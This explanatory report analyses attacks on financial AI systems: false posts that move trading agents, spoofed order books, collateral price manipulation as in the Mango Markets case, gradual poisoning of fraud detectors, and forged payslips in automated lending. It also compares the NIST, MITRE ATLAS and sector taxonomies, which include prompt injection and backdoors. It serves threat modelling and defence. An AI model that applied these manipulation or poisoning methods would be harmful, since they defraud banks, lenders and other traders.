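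The figure for a single agent is the least reliable, because Bucci and colleagues found that the law held well only for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. The constant is also uncertain. It averaged 0.842 in Tokyo, which would reduce the 0.25% figure to 0.21%. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated it for Apple shares at 0.69 before correcting for bias and 0.34 afterwards, which would give 0.17% or 0.09%.

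But if all 1,000 agents reacted to a post within ten seconds, the price might jump much further than 0.25% and then partly recover. At $1 billion a day, $16 million is about six minutes of normal trading, so the agents would be trading at about 37 times the usual rate. Bucci and colleagues left out orders that took two minutes or less, so their results provide little evidence about such a burst.

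### Whether trading models really act alike

Wang and Saxena assume that many agents read the same posts and react alike. Their tests partly support this, because the same false headlines changed many decisions by models from three companies. But they had picked the headlines that worked best on one of those models, and they didn't test whether the agents would trade at the same moment. They also don't know how many agents read the same feed.

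Regulators have mostly described correlated AI trading as a possibility. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, amplifying the shock. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had listed market correlations among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024. In an October 2025 report on monitoring AI, it found that authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked data. Few firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey let AI agents execute trades, which is a reason to doubt that the scenario is already widespread, but simpler trading programs can also act alike.

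Some experimental evidence suggests that language models don't automatically herd. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models repeat classic trading experiments in which each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what others have done. The models relied more on their own hints than people had and followed the crowd less. This is only modestly reassuring about false news, because a false headline gives every agent the same wrong hint, so they can all make the same trade without copying one another.

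### Feedback and the 2010 flash crash

A price change can also cause more trades, because the price is itself an input to many programs. Suppose every 1% fall leads other traders to sell enough to lower the price by a further fraction b of that amount. An initial fall of d then grows to

d / (1 − b)

An initial fall of 0.25% becomes 0.5% if b is 0.5, and 2.5% if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the fall continues until something else stops it. Nobody knows b in advance, and it probably rises in a panic, when traders who normally buy after a fall stay away.

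The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented example of feedback between trading programs. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the US futures regulator, the CFTC, attributed much of the crash to an automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As the market fell, high-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

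Volume was thus a market-mediated input to the selling program, and someone who inflated it on purpose could have had the same effect.

Others dispute the regulators' account. CME, the exchange where the futures traded, replied that the order was a legitimate hedge, that it made up less than 9% of volume while it ran, and that more than half of it was filled while prices were recovering. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) found that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but did add to the selling pressure. Navinder Singh Sarao, the trader whom US authorities later linked to the crash, pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) concluded that spoofing was unlikely to have caused it.

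### Why moving a price does not by itself earn money

Suppose a trader's purchases steadily raise a share price from $10.00 to $10.10, at an average cost of $10.05. Selling the same number of shares pushes the price back to $10.00, and the trader receives $10.05 on average, breaking even before fees. If the price falls to $10.06 before the selling starts, the trader receives about $10.01 on average and loses four cents a share.

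In economics, a round trip is a series of trades that ends with the same holding it began with. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) gives Huberman and Stanzl's 2004 definition of price manipulation, which is a round trip with a negative expected cost. Such a strategy earns money on average purely from its own effect on prices. *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool* (2012) explains that this worries theorists because a manipulator could make the profit nearly certain by enlarging and repeating the trades.

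Huberman and Stanzl showed that if trades move the price permanently and the market's response doesn't vary over time, the price change has to be proportional to the size of the trade. Otherwise, a trader could profit just by buying shares and selling them again in trades of different sizes. For example, suppose each trade of n lots, with 100 shares to a lot, permanently moved the price by √n cents. Buying nine lots one at a time would raise the price by nine cents, and the trader would pay an average of five cents a share above the starting price. Selling all nine in one trade would lower the price by only three cents, so the trader would receive six cents a share above the starting price and make $9 on the 900 shares.

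This trick doesn't work under the square-root law, because impact depends on the total size of the order and not on how the trader divides it. Whether other tricks work depends on how quickly impact fades. Gatheral (2010) found that they can work if impact is nonlinear and fades exponentially. Tsaknaki and colleagues also identify nonlinearity as the main source of profitable manipulation in the model they study. In the model from *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), however, no round trip is profitable on average.

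In real markets, how far a trade moves the price can also change during the day. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives the example of trading euros for dollars. Few people trade that pair during Tokyo hours, so a manipulator might buy then, when each purchase moves the price further, and sell during London or New York hours, when selling moves it less.

A manipulator is more likely to profit if other traders react to the manipulator's trades. Allen and Gale showed in *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992) that a trader with no inside information can profit by buying shares and then selling them, as long as other investors think the buyer may have such information. Those investors raise their estimate of the share's value, and the manipulator sells at the higher price. A price-prediction model can make the same error without estimating what the buyer knows. If similar purchases came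 before price rises in its training data, it forecasts a rise.

### How a predictable buyer pays a manipulator

A manipulator's expected profit is

profit = q × Δ − k − ℓ − p × F

- q is the value of the manipulator's position.
- Δ is the price change while the manipulator holds it, as a fraction.
- k is the cost of trading, including the effect of the manipulator's own orders on the price.
- ℓ is the loss on orders meant only to mislead, if somebody fills them.
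- p is the chance of a penalty, and F is its size.

Suppose a manipulator buys $1 million of the share in the table and waits for the purchase's effect on the price to fade. A false post then leads 1,000 agents to raise the price by 0.25%, and the manipulator sells. The price rise is worth about $2,500. By the square-root law, a $1 million order moves the price by 0.063%, and the manipulator loses two-thirds of that on average in each trade, or about $420 when buying and $420 when selling. Fees of 0.01% on each trade cost $200 in total. The manipulator places no misleading orders that could be filled at a loss, so the profit is $1,460. A 0.3% chance of a $500,000 fine is enough to cancel it.

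Before fees and penalties, the manipulator's profit in this example peaks at about $3,400, with a position of $4 million. At $9 million, the cost of the manipulator's own trades cancels out the whole gain. If the price then returns to its starting point, the agents' owners lose about $27,000 in total, but most of that goes to whoever happened to sell them the shares.

If the manipulator holds the shares for long, unrelated price moves affect the profit more than any of these amounts. A share with 2% daily volatility typically moves about 0.8% in an hour, three times as far as the agents push it, but only about 0.1% in a minute. A victim that reacts immediately is therefore worth more to a manipulator than one that takes hours.

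Wang and Saxena estimate that someone trading ahead of misled agents could earn roughly $10 per agent in a thinly traded stock, or $10,000 from 1,000 agents. The attacker they study can post but has no capital or broker, so couldn't collect any of this money. Even if an attacker does trade, others may take the profit. In Miot's simulated market, the attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while ordinary investors' average loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000.

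### Loans and payments need no price move

If 1,000 automated lenders each approve a false application for $16,000, they pay out $16 million to people who may never repay. If 1,000 trading agents each buy $16,000 of shares, the agents' owners still have the shares and lose about $27,000 in the example above. A lending error can cost hundreds of times as much as a trading error involving the same amount of money. The lending loss also grows in direct proportion to the number of lenders, while the price change caused by trading grows only with the square root of the number of agents.

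An attacker who borrows money doesn't need a market position or a buyer, because the lender pays them directly. The same is true when a fraud detector approves a stolen-card payment or a transfer to a thief's account. Similar models still increase the risk. If ten banks buy the same fraud-detection service, a method of disguising fraud that works at one may work at the other nine.

Lenders and banks can protect themselves by delaying a transaction, but traders often can't. A bank can hold an unusual transfer for an hour while it calls the customer, and the customer usually loses little. A trading program that waits an hour to check a news report has probably missed the intended price.

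Some automatic lending does depend on prices, because the lender decides how much to lend from the market value of the borrower's collateral.

### A loan against a manipulated price

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform run by programs on a blockchain. The lending program looked up the current price of a borrower's collateral and lent accordingly, without using machine learning.

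Eisenberg used accounts he controlled to take both sides of a large futures trade in MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges from which Mango took its prices, and the price rose more than tenfold in less than an hour. One of his accounts now had a very large paper gain, and he borrowed other customers' money against it.

He could not have sold that much MNGO anywhere near the inflated price, because his own selling would have pushed the price down. The loan let him turn the position into money without selling it. In the profit equation, this made q very large and removed most of the cost of exiting the position. He later returned about $67 million.

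Eisenberg called this a successful and legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 a federal judge vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports. The judge vacated the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place, so that part of the ruling didn't establish that the conduct was legal.

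The wire-fraud acquittal depended on whether anyone had lied. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found that Mango had no terms of service and hadn't required users to promise repayment. The platform had also measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg hadn't misrepresented it. What Mango's code allowed could help define fair conduct on Mango, but the court didn't treat it as relevant to his trades on other exchanges, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025).

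Prosecutors appealed the acquittal in December 2025. They argue that Mango's user guide explained what borrowers owed, and that its program was "not meaningfully different" from the software banks use to approve loans. The appeal seems to be undecided so far. An ordinary bank would probably have an easier case, because borrowers must state an income and agree to repay on its application form.

A second case concerned programs that bought too predictably. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of luring cryptocurrency trading bots into a trap in April 2023 and using a software bug to take $25 million in 12 seconds. A judge acquitted them on 16 November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found that they hadn't misrepresented anything through their trades and weren't using a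 regulated market that banned what they did. A trader who tried something similar with shares would be subject to a regulated market's rules, including the ban on spoofing, so these rulings don't make p × F small everywhere.

### Limits, price checks, halts and kill switches

Limits on orders and positions cap what one firm can lose. The SEC requires brokers to check orders against such limits before sending them to an exchange, and Knight was the first firm it punished for breaking that rule. But limits at each firm don't control the total, so a thousand agents can each stay within a $20,000 limit and still move the price together. An attacker could also use up a rival's limit by placing misleading orders that lead the rival's program to buy until it reaches its maximum. The program then couldn't buy more when a real opportunity appeared.

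Price checks reject orders that are too far from a recent price. In the flash crash, some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000, and a simple check would have blocked those trades. It wouldn't block purchases that raise a price by 0.25%. The check also depends on an unmanipulated reference price, which Mango didn't have. Averaging the reference price over time limits the effect of brief manipulation. If a lender values collateral at its average price over 24 hours, and a manipulator holds the price at ten times its normal level for half an hour, the collateral's value rises by about 19% instead of 900%. But the average also responds slowly to a genuine collapse, so the lender would lend too much against a failing token for several hours.

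A trading halt interrupts feedback and gives people time to check the facts. During the flash crash, the futures market paused automatically for five seconds, and prices then recovered. US exchanges have since introduced price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The market-wide halt requires a 7% fall in the S&P 500, so the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, which moved the index by only about 1%, wouldn't have triggered it.

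An attacker could try to cause a halt in a thinly traded share, perhaps to stop other people from selling. This would be a risky way to make money, because the attacker couldn't sell during the halt either. Someone with a position in a related share or fund might still gain. US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in over 470 shares and funds on 24 August 2015, with no known attack, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

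A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would have avoided most of the 45 minutes of unwanted trading, but it would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought. A bank can do the equivalent by suspending instant loans or transfers, which stops the losses but also turns away honest customers.

Many kill switches trigger automatically once losses reach a set amount. A competitor who knows or guesses that amount might spend money to push a rival past it, then trade with less competition. The traders in Miot's simulation have such a rule, which cancels their orders and bars them from trading after a large enough loss. Switching off is also less safe when many firms do it together. In the flash crash, falling prices led many automated traders to pause under their own risk controls. The pauses protected each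 firm but together removed most of the buyers, and some of the sell orders that kept arriving traded at a cent a share.

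## How general attack taxonomies treat these constraints

An attack taxonomy is a published set of attack categories with agreed names, which a bank can use to describe an attack on one of its models. The best-known taxonomies cover AI in every industry. Zeng and colleagues argue that such general work abstracts away four things that matter in finance: inputs that attackers reach through a market, limits on cost and feasibility, continuous retraining, and automated actions that magnify an error. Their examples of general work include the 2024 edition of the NIST taxonomy, which NIST replaced in March 2025.

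### What the NIST taxonomy records

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as a fraud detector, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. They classify attacks on predictive models along four dimensions.

- **Learning stage.** The attack takes place during training or after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants to stop others from using the system (availability), make it give outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), or extract information about the model or its training data (privacy).
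- **Capabilities.** The attacker may control the training data, the model, the source code or the test data, which are the inputs a deployed model receives. The attacker may also be able to query the model. A sixth entry, "label limit", covers attackers who can't choose the labels on training examples.
- **Knowledge.** The attack is white-box, black-box or something in between, which they call gray-box. An outsider who knows how a trading firm condenses the order book, but not what its model does with the result, has gray-box knowledge.

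None of these dimensions covers the cost of an attack, although the text discusses money in places. It notes, for example, that attackers with small budgets could control part of a public training set by buying some of the web domains that supply its data.

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues discuss feasible inputs mainly in connection with cybersecurity. They report that attack methods designed for images produce impossible records when applied to network traffic. They also describe work by Pierazzi and colleagues, who distinguish the numbers a malware detector receives from the program an attacker has to write to produce them. Card thieves have the same difficulty, because they control the payment but not the numbers calculated from it.

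Several examples involve retraining. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from the running plant, because its normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter as it learned. Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which then misclassified that family.

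Vassilev and colleagues discuss automated action most clearly in the part on generative AI. They warn that software may turn a model's output into a command and run it without human supervision. An AI agent can then feed the result back into its own input.

In general attack taxonomies, the closest equivalent to a market-mediated input is a physically realisable attack, such as printed glasses frames that fool a face-recognition system. But an order may not stay where the attacker places it, unlike glasses or stickers on a stop sign.

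### MITRE ATLAS and the banks' own framework

ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE (MITRE, 2026). It lists tactics (the attacker's aims at each step), techniques (ways of achieving them), defences and case studies. In September 2025 it contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

ATLAS has since switched to monthly releases and gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques from a project with industry, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Five banks took part in the project, including JPMorganChase and Citigroup.

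Each technique has a maturity grade based on the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. Most attacks on price predictors and credit models would probably get that grade, since researchers have tested them only on recorded data. Neither NIST's four dimensions nor the categories of Zeng and colleagues include such a grade.

ATLAS also has an entry for financial harm, which covers the loss of money or property through theft, fraud or pressure to pay the attacker, according to the copy in PromptRiskDB's *Financial Harm*. Another entry, MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, covers attacks that degrade a model over time and mentions the time and money the victim wastes on repairs. Both entries describe the victim's losses, but a bank also needs to know the attacker's costs and gains to judge whether an attack is worthwhile to the attacker.

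FS-ISAC is an organisation through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, but its *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) does not offer a finance-specific scheme. It borrows definitions from NIST and concentrates on generative AI. The threats it lists include prompt injection, model theft and hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). It also lists "excessive agency", or giving a model too much freedom to act, which is relevant to automated execution.

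FS-ISAC compares its framework with NIST's broader guide to AI risk and lists what it adds, including deepfakes, privacy controls and the security of AI assistants. None of the listed additions concerns market-mediated inputs, attack costs or retraining. FS-ISAC describes its framework as "sufficiently sector-agnostic" to help other industries.

### Three stages and 17 types

Zeng and colleagues divide the life of a financial model into three stages and sort attacks into 17 types, numbered S1 to S17.

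| Stage | Method | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Data poisoning | S1 changes labels; S2 changes input values; S3 adds whole training examples |
| Training and updating | Model poisoning | S4 distorts a whole model update; S5 distorts selected parts of one; S6 plants a backdoor |
| Deployment and inference | Evasion | S7 changes selected inputs; S8 takes one gradient step; S9 searches over many steps; S10 reuses an attack across inputs or models |
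| Operation, monitoring and feedback | Prompt injection | S11 alters characters; S12 alters words; S13 adds instructions; S14 hides instructions in outside documents |
| Operation, monitoring and feedback | Deepfakes against identity checks | S15 invents a face; S16 swaps faces; S17 designs a fake to evade detectors |

Grouping updating with training is an improvement because it makes clear that attackers can still poison a bank's model after launch. The discussion of each type also covers its likely financial consequences.

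The attack types are less specific to finance than the argument for them. Most describe which part of the data an attacker changes or how the attacker calculates the change, and would apply equally well to a spam filter. None depends on whether the attacker has to trade or what the attack costs. The final stage has "feedback" in its name but includes only prompt injection and deepfakes, so the taxonomy has no type for an error that spreads from one firm's trades to another firm's model.

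Many of the examples also come from outside finance. The survey describes 15 studies of poisoning in detail but reports results on financial data for only four of them. At least six of the others used images. Another attacked a system that recommends cloud services, and Zeng and colleagues say the attack would also work on systems that recommend investment products. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but banks check and record their customers in ways that a cloud-service directory may not.

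This affects the survey's risk ratings. Zeng and colleagues rate S3 as a "very high" priority, partly because it could make automated loan approvals drift over many updates. Their example of such drift is an experiment by Zhan and colleagues that used made-up data points, not loan data. The survey mentions the more relevant experiment on Italian bank transfers only briefly.

More of the evidence on evasion comes from financial data, but using financial data doesn't guarantee a realistic attacker. In one study the survey describes, Fok and colleagues attacked a simple fraud model and found that 94% of the attack's effect carried over to a random forest. However, they altered anonymised inputs in a public card dataset, and a thief can't set those inputs directly. For deepfakes, by contrast, pictures of faces are the right test data, because a bank's remote identity check examines faces.

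### A spoofed order book and a slowly poisoned fraud model

Two invented cases show what the taxonomies capture. In the first, a spoofer owns 1,000 shares and places large buy orders it plans to cancel. A rival's model predicts that the price will rise, so the rival's trading program buys the spoofer's shares at a higher price. The spoofer then cancels the buy orders.

In the other, a thief controls a bank customer's account and sends slightly larger transfers each week. The customer doesn't notice, and each retraining makes the bank's fraud detector more likely to accept such transfers.

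| Case | NIST | ATLAS | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed order book | Evasion; integrity; control of test data; black-box or gray-box | Craft Adversarial Data, Evade AI Model, Financial Harm | S9 if the spoofer calculates the orders by a step-by-step search, otherwise probably S7 |
| Slowly poisoned fraud model | Targeted poisoning; integrity; control of training data but not labels | Poison Training Data, Financial Harm | S3 |

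NIST's scheme records the spoofer's goal and level of knowledge. MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* includes manual as well as calculated changes, so it fits a human spoofer who relies on experience. The survey's entry on order-book attacks has the most financial detail, including the attacker's limited capital and the need to trade whole shares. But those details come from the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, not from the category it is placed in, S9, which also includes attacks on images of handwritten digits.

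Some general definitions don't fit spoofing well. The examples in MITRE's *Evade AI Model* include getting past a virus scanner or a biometric login, where the attacker wants the model to miss something, whereas a spoofer wants the model to react to false orders. NIST defines an integrity attack as one that makes a system perform badly and produce predictions that suit the attacker. If the victim's model predicts a price rise and the victim's own buying then causes it, the prediction suits the spoofer but is also correct, so it is unclear whether the definition applies.

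NIST's dimensions also don't separate the spoofer from a dishonest broker who alters the price data on their way to the victim, because both control test data and attack integrity. Yet only the spoofer risks an unwanted trade, and the two attacks call for different defences. Zeng and colleagues' scheme might put the broker in S10, but only if the broker reuses one precalculated change. A spoofer could do the same with a fixed sequence of orders.

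Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The account thief also needs to control both, because each transfer has to get past the current detector before it can influence the next detector.

NIST's taxonomy covers attacks in which someone other than the attacker labels the training data, as when antivirus software labels malware samples. This fits the thief's case, because the bank labels the transfers and the thief has no direct control over the labels. But the attack depends on those labels being wrong, and they stay wrong only until the customer complains. The taxonomy doesn't include that delay, so a bank would need to add it.

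In MITRE ATLAS, *Poison Training Data* describes a thief who poisons a bank's data better than *Erode Dataset Integrity* does. The latter covers attackers who poison data to make it less useful, reduce trust in it and waste the victim's resources, whereas the thief wants the bank to keep trusting its data.

S3 describes the gradual build-up best, since Zeng and colleagues discuss small changes that accumulate over many updates. But it doesn't distinguish the thief from a bank employee who can insert thousands of false records into the database without stealing from anyone or getting a transfer past the detector.

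### The case for leaving the details to users

Vassilev and colleagues present their taxonomy as a starting point for other standards and guides. Like FS-ISAC, they don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. A bank can use the category "control of test data" and add what that control costs an attacker in its own case. A general taxonomy should not include prices, since the price of a stolen card may change long before the next edition.

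Attackers in other fields also have budgets and constraints, and general security research is not always about unconstrained attackers and fixed models. Some of the earliest research on attack costs concerned spam filters. Malware authors have to disguise a program while keeping it working. The models in the Gmail, VirusTotal and industrial examples all continue to learn.

This reply defends general taxonomies convincingly, but a bank that fills in only the standard categories could easily treat attackers with different constraints as equally dangerous. NIST treats each capability as something an attacker either has or lacks, so "query access" covers both a researcher with 1,000 free attempts and a thief who may lose a $20 card at each refusal.

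MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, or F3 (MITRE, 2026), suggests a sensible compromise. It is separate from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, but modelled on it. F3 adds two tactics that are not in ATT&CK. Positioning covers what fraudsters do after gaining access to prepare for the fraud, which would probably include building up an account's history. Monetization covers how they turn stolen assets into something they can use. SecurityWeek quotes MITRE as saying that success in fraud depends on "moving and extracting value, not just gaining access".

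MITRE also adjusted some existing definitions but kept ATT&CK's basic structure. Financial firms could extend the AI attack taxonomies in the same way. F3 alone wouldn't be enough, because it describes fraudsters' behavior rather than how models fail.

### Which constraints are peculiar to finance

**Market-mediated inputs** are partly peculiar to finance. Fake reviews and false posts can mislead models in many industries, and other people can respond to them. But other traders can also respond to an attacker's order by filling it, which leaves the attacker holding shares. That happens only in markets, so it affects price predictors and loans against traded collateral but not ordinary card-fraud detection or credit scoring. Zeng and colleagues are right that general taxonomies handle this badly.

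Limits on cost and feasibility are common across security, and finance differs mainly in how easily a defender can quantify them. A thief's costs and takings are both in money, and a bank knows the size of each payment. An attacker's gain from getting one piece of malware past a scanner is harder to price. The accounting rules for a loan file are specific to finance, but the rules for network traffic can be just as strict.

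Continuous retraining is also common in security, and several of the best-documented real attacks that exploit it come from outside finance. Retraining is a harder problem in lending than in short-term price prediction because labels arrive later. Lending and price prediction probably differ more from each other in this respect than finance in general differs from spam filtering.

**Automated execution** exists in many industries, but in finance the automated action can pay the attacker directly. When a fraud detector misses a fraudulent payment, the attacker can receive the money within seconds. A car that misreads an altered road sign may kill someone, but the error doesn't normally transfer money to the person who altered the sign. In markets, one firm's trades also change the data that other firms' models use.

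The usual measures of a model's performance may also fail to show these losses. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks by Piazza and colleagues on Bitcoin-trading agents. The damage to the agents' wealth often didn't appear in their total reward score.

### A template for a financial threat model

A financial firm can keep NIST's terms for the attacker's goal and knowledge and add four questions. The table gives the answers for the two cases above.

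| Question | Spoofed order book | Slowly poisoned fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the input? | Anyone who can trade on the exchange, though others may fill the orders or react to them | Someone with control of a customer's account; the bank chooses the labels |
| At what price? | Capital tied up in orders, losses if they fill, and the risk of a penalty | The cost of getting into the account, and the loss of it if the detector flags a transfer |
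| For how long does it work? | Until the orders fill, the price moves away or the victim changes its model | Until the customer complains or the bank blocks the account |
| Which action pays? | The victim's program buys the spoofer's shares at a raised price | The bank releases a transfer to the thief |

The answers should be specific enough for someone to check. "A trader" is too vague for the first question if the attack needs an account with unusually fast access to the exchange. The price should include the cost of failed attempts, and the firm should give a range if it doesn't know the exact figure. The date of the next retraining matters for the time limit only if the new training data will contain correctly labelled examples of the attack.

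Identifying the profitable action also keeps a firm from counting a wrong output as a loss when it has no effect, such as when a trading agent decides to sell shares it doesn't own and can't sell short.

The same questions apply to a loan application. Suppose a lender automatically pays out loans of up to $12,000 and accepts a payslip as proof of income. The applicant fills in the income field and can support a false figure with a forged payslip, which costs $100. The forgery has to work only once, and the applicant profits when the lender transfers $12,000 that they don't intend to repay. Even weekly retraining would do little to stop the first wave of such applications, because the lender's records would show no missed payments until the first instalments were due.

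## Whether financial firms need models hardened against attack

A firm that knows how someone could attack its model still has to decide how much to spend on defending it. It can harden the model, usually through adversarial training, so that likely disguises no longer work. Researchers call this a robust model. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies don't need one yet, because attacks are rare, hardening is expensive and reduces accuracy, and ordinary controls often work better. Raff and Benaroch also worked on the study of falsified annual reports.

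### Which attacks an average firm should expect

Raff and colleagues rate nine combinations of attack and attacker.

| Attack | Black-box | Partial knowledge | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |

The researchers rate an attack as realistic if it has a reasonable chance of success and a robust model would help against it, and as solvable if firms already have good defences that don't involve hardening. An unrealistic attack is unlikely unless the firm is negligent, and an impractical one requires so much information that it costs the attacker too much. These ratings are judgements about an average company, not measurements.

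Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks as impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could just alter the medical record. An intruder who can copy a bank's fraud detector may also be able to approve payments directly. In tests they cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

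The poisoning rating is reasonable for attempts to shift a whole model, but less convincing for a thief who manipulates a few customers' payment histories. In the experiment on Italian bank data, that manipulation took only about 100 transfers.

### Cheaper ways to stop an attack

A firm can make attacks more difficult without using a hardened model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring users to register before they can query the model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining every quarter so that a method of evading the model soon stops working.

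They also recommend having experts check a random sample of decisions to estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are. If the experts check 3,000 approved payments and find no attacks, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 checks, or 2,500 hours of work at five minutes each.

A firm can protect training data by digitally signing each record together with its label, so that any later change invalidates the signature. This would expose an employee who altered labels in a bank's database, but not a thief whose transfer the bank had mistaken for a genuine one, because the bank would have signed the wrong label itself.

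Raff and colleagues considered how such controls would have worked in eight cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS. In one, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter from information the product added to emails, then used the copy to get past the real filter. Other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked. Hardening was one of the few good options for the antivirus company Cylance, because anyone could buy its product and study the model inside.

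Criminals stole money in only one of the eight cases. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. That would probably have stopped the fraud more reliably than a better face-recognition model, but a bank that lets customers open accounts by phone might lose some customers if it required a visit.

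None of the eight cases involves a trading model, a credit scorer or a card-fraud detector. The paper makes an exception for banks and other financial institutions, which it says face a continuous threat because successful attacks can be so profitable. It advises them to assess each model's risk, harden the models most at risk, and improve the controls around them.

### How much accuracy is worth giving up

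Raff and colleagues compare the cost of errors with and without hardening. The two are equal when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

- p is the share of the model's decisions that involve an attack.
- A is the ordinary model's accuracy when nobody is attacking.
- z is the accuracy lost through hardening.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and cₐ is the cost of an error on an attacked case.

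The left side is the ordinary model, which every attack fools. The right side is the hardened model. No attack fools it, but it makes ordinary mistakes slightly more often, including on attacked cases. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

If an error on an attacked case costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting is

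z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The paper's simplified equation omits a z and doesn't follow from the first, but its result for equal costs is correct. With k = 1, the formula becomes z = pA. A model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its decisions can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the hardened version must be at least 94.05% accurate. The table gives the largest acceptable loss, in percentage points, for a model with 95% accuracy.

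| Share of decisions attacked | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

These figures are too generous to hardening, because real attacks sometimes fail against ordinary models and succeed against hardened ones. When attacks are rare, a more realistic rule is that hardening pays if

k × q > z

where q is the share of all decisions that are successful attacks which hardening would prevent.

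The experiment on Italian bank transfers gives some idea of z. The defence caused between 67 and 414 extra false alarms per 10,000 genuine transfers, so z was between 0.67 and 4.14 percentage points. If a false alarm costs the bank €5 and a missed fraud costs €1,000, k is 200. Hardening then saves money if it prevents at least one successful attack per 30,000 transfers at the lower value of z, or one per 4,800 at the higher value. In the simulation, roughly one transfer in 5,000 to 10,000 was a fraud that got past an undefended detector. Even if the defence stopped all of those frauds, it would be worthwhile for only some detectors. A real bank might face far fewer attacks, since the researchers chose how many customers' devices to infect.

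Hardening also has an upfront cost, which the firm has to recover over many decisions. Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. That estimate comes from work on image classifiers, and many banks' fraud models are much cheaper to train. Suppose hardening costs $450,000 upfront and reduces accuracy from 95% to 94.5%, every error costs $10, and attacks affect 1% of decisions. The firm saves 4.5 cents per decision, so it needs ten million decisions to recover the upfront cost. A bank with a million payments a day could do that in ten days, but a lender with 50,000 applications a year would need 200 years.

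### Why fraud changes the calculation

In fraud detection, k can be large. If a false alarm costs a bank $5 in staff time and annoyance, and a disguised payment costs it $500, then k is 100. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about lending. A lender that mistakenly approves an ordinary borrower may recover some of the money through voluntary repayment or the courts, but a criminal may already have moved it abroad.

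Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate. A bank should therefore count extra false alarms and extra missed frauds separately and weight each by its cost.

The value of p depends on what counts as an attack. Most stolen-card payments involve no attempt to fool the model, and an ordinary detector already catches many of them, so counting them all in p would exaggerate the benefit of hardening. But counting only attacks computed with an algorithm would leave out payments that thieves disguise by trial and error.

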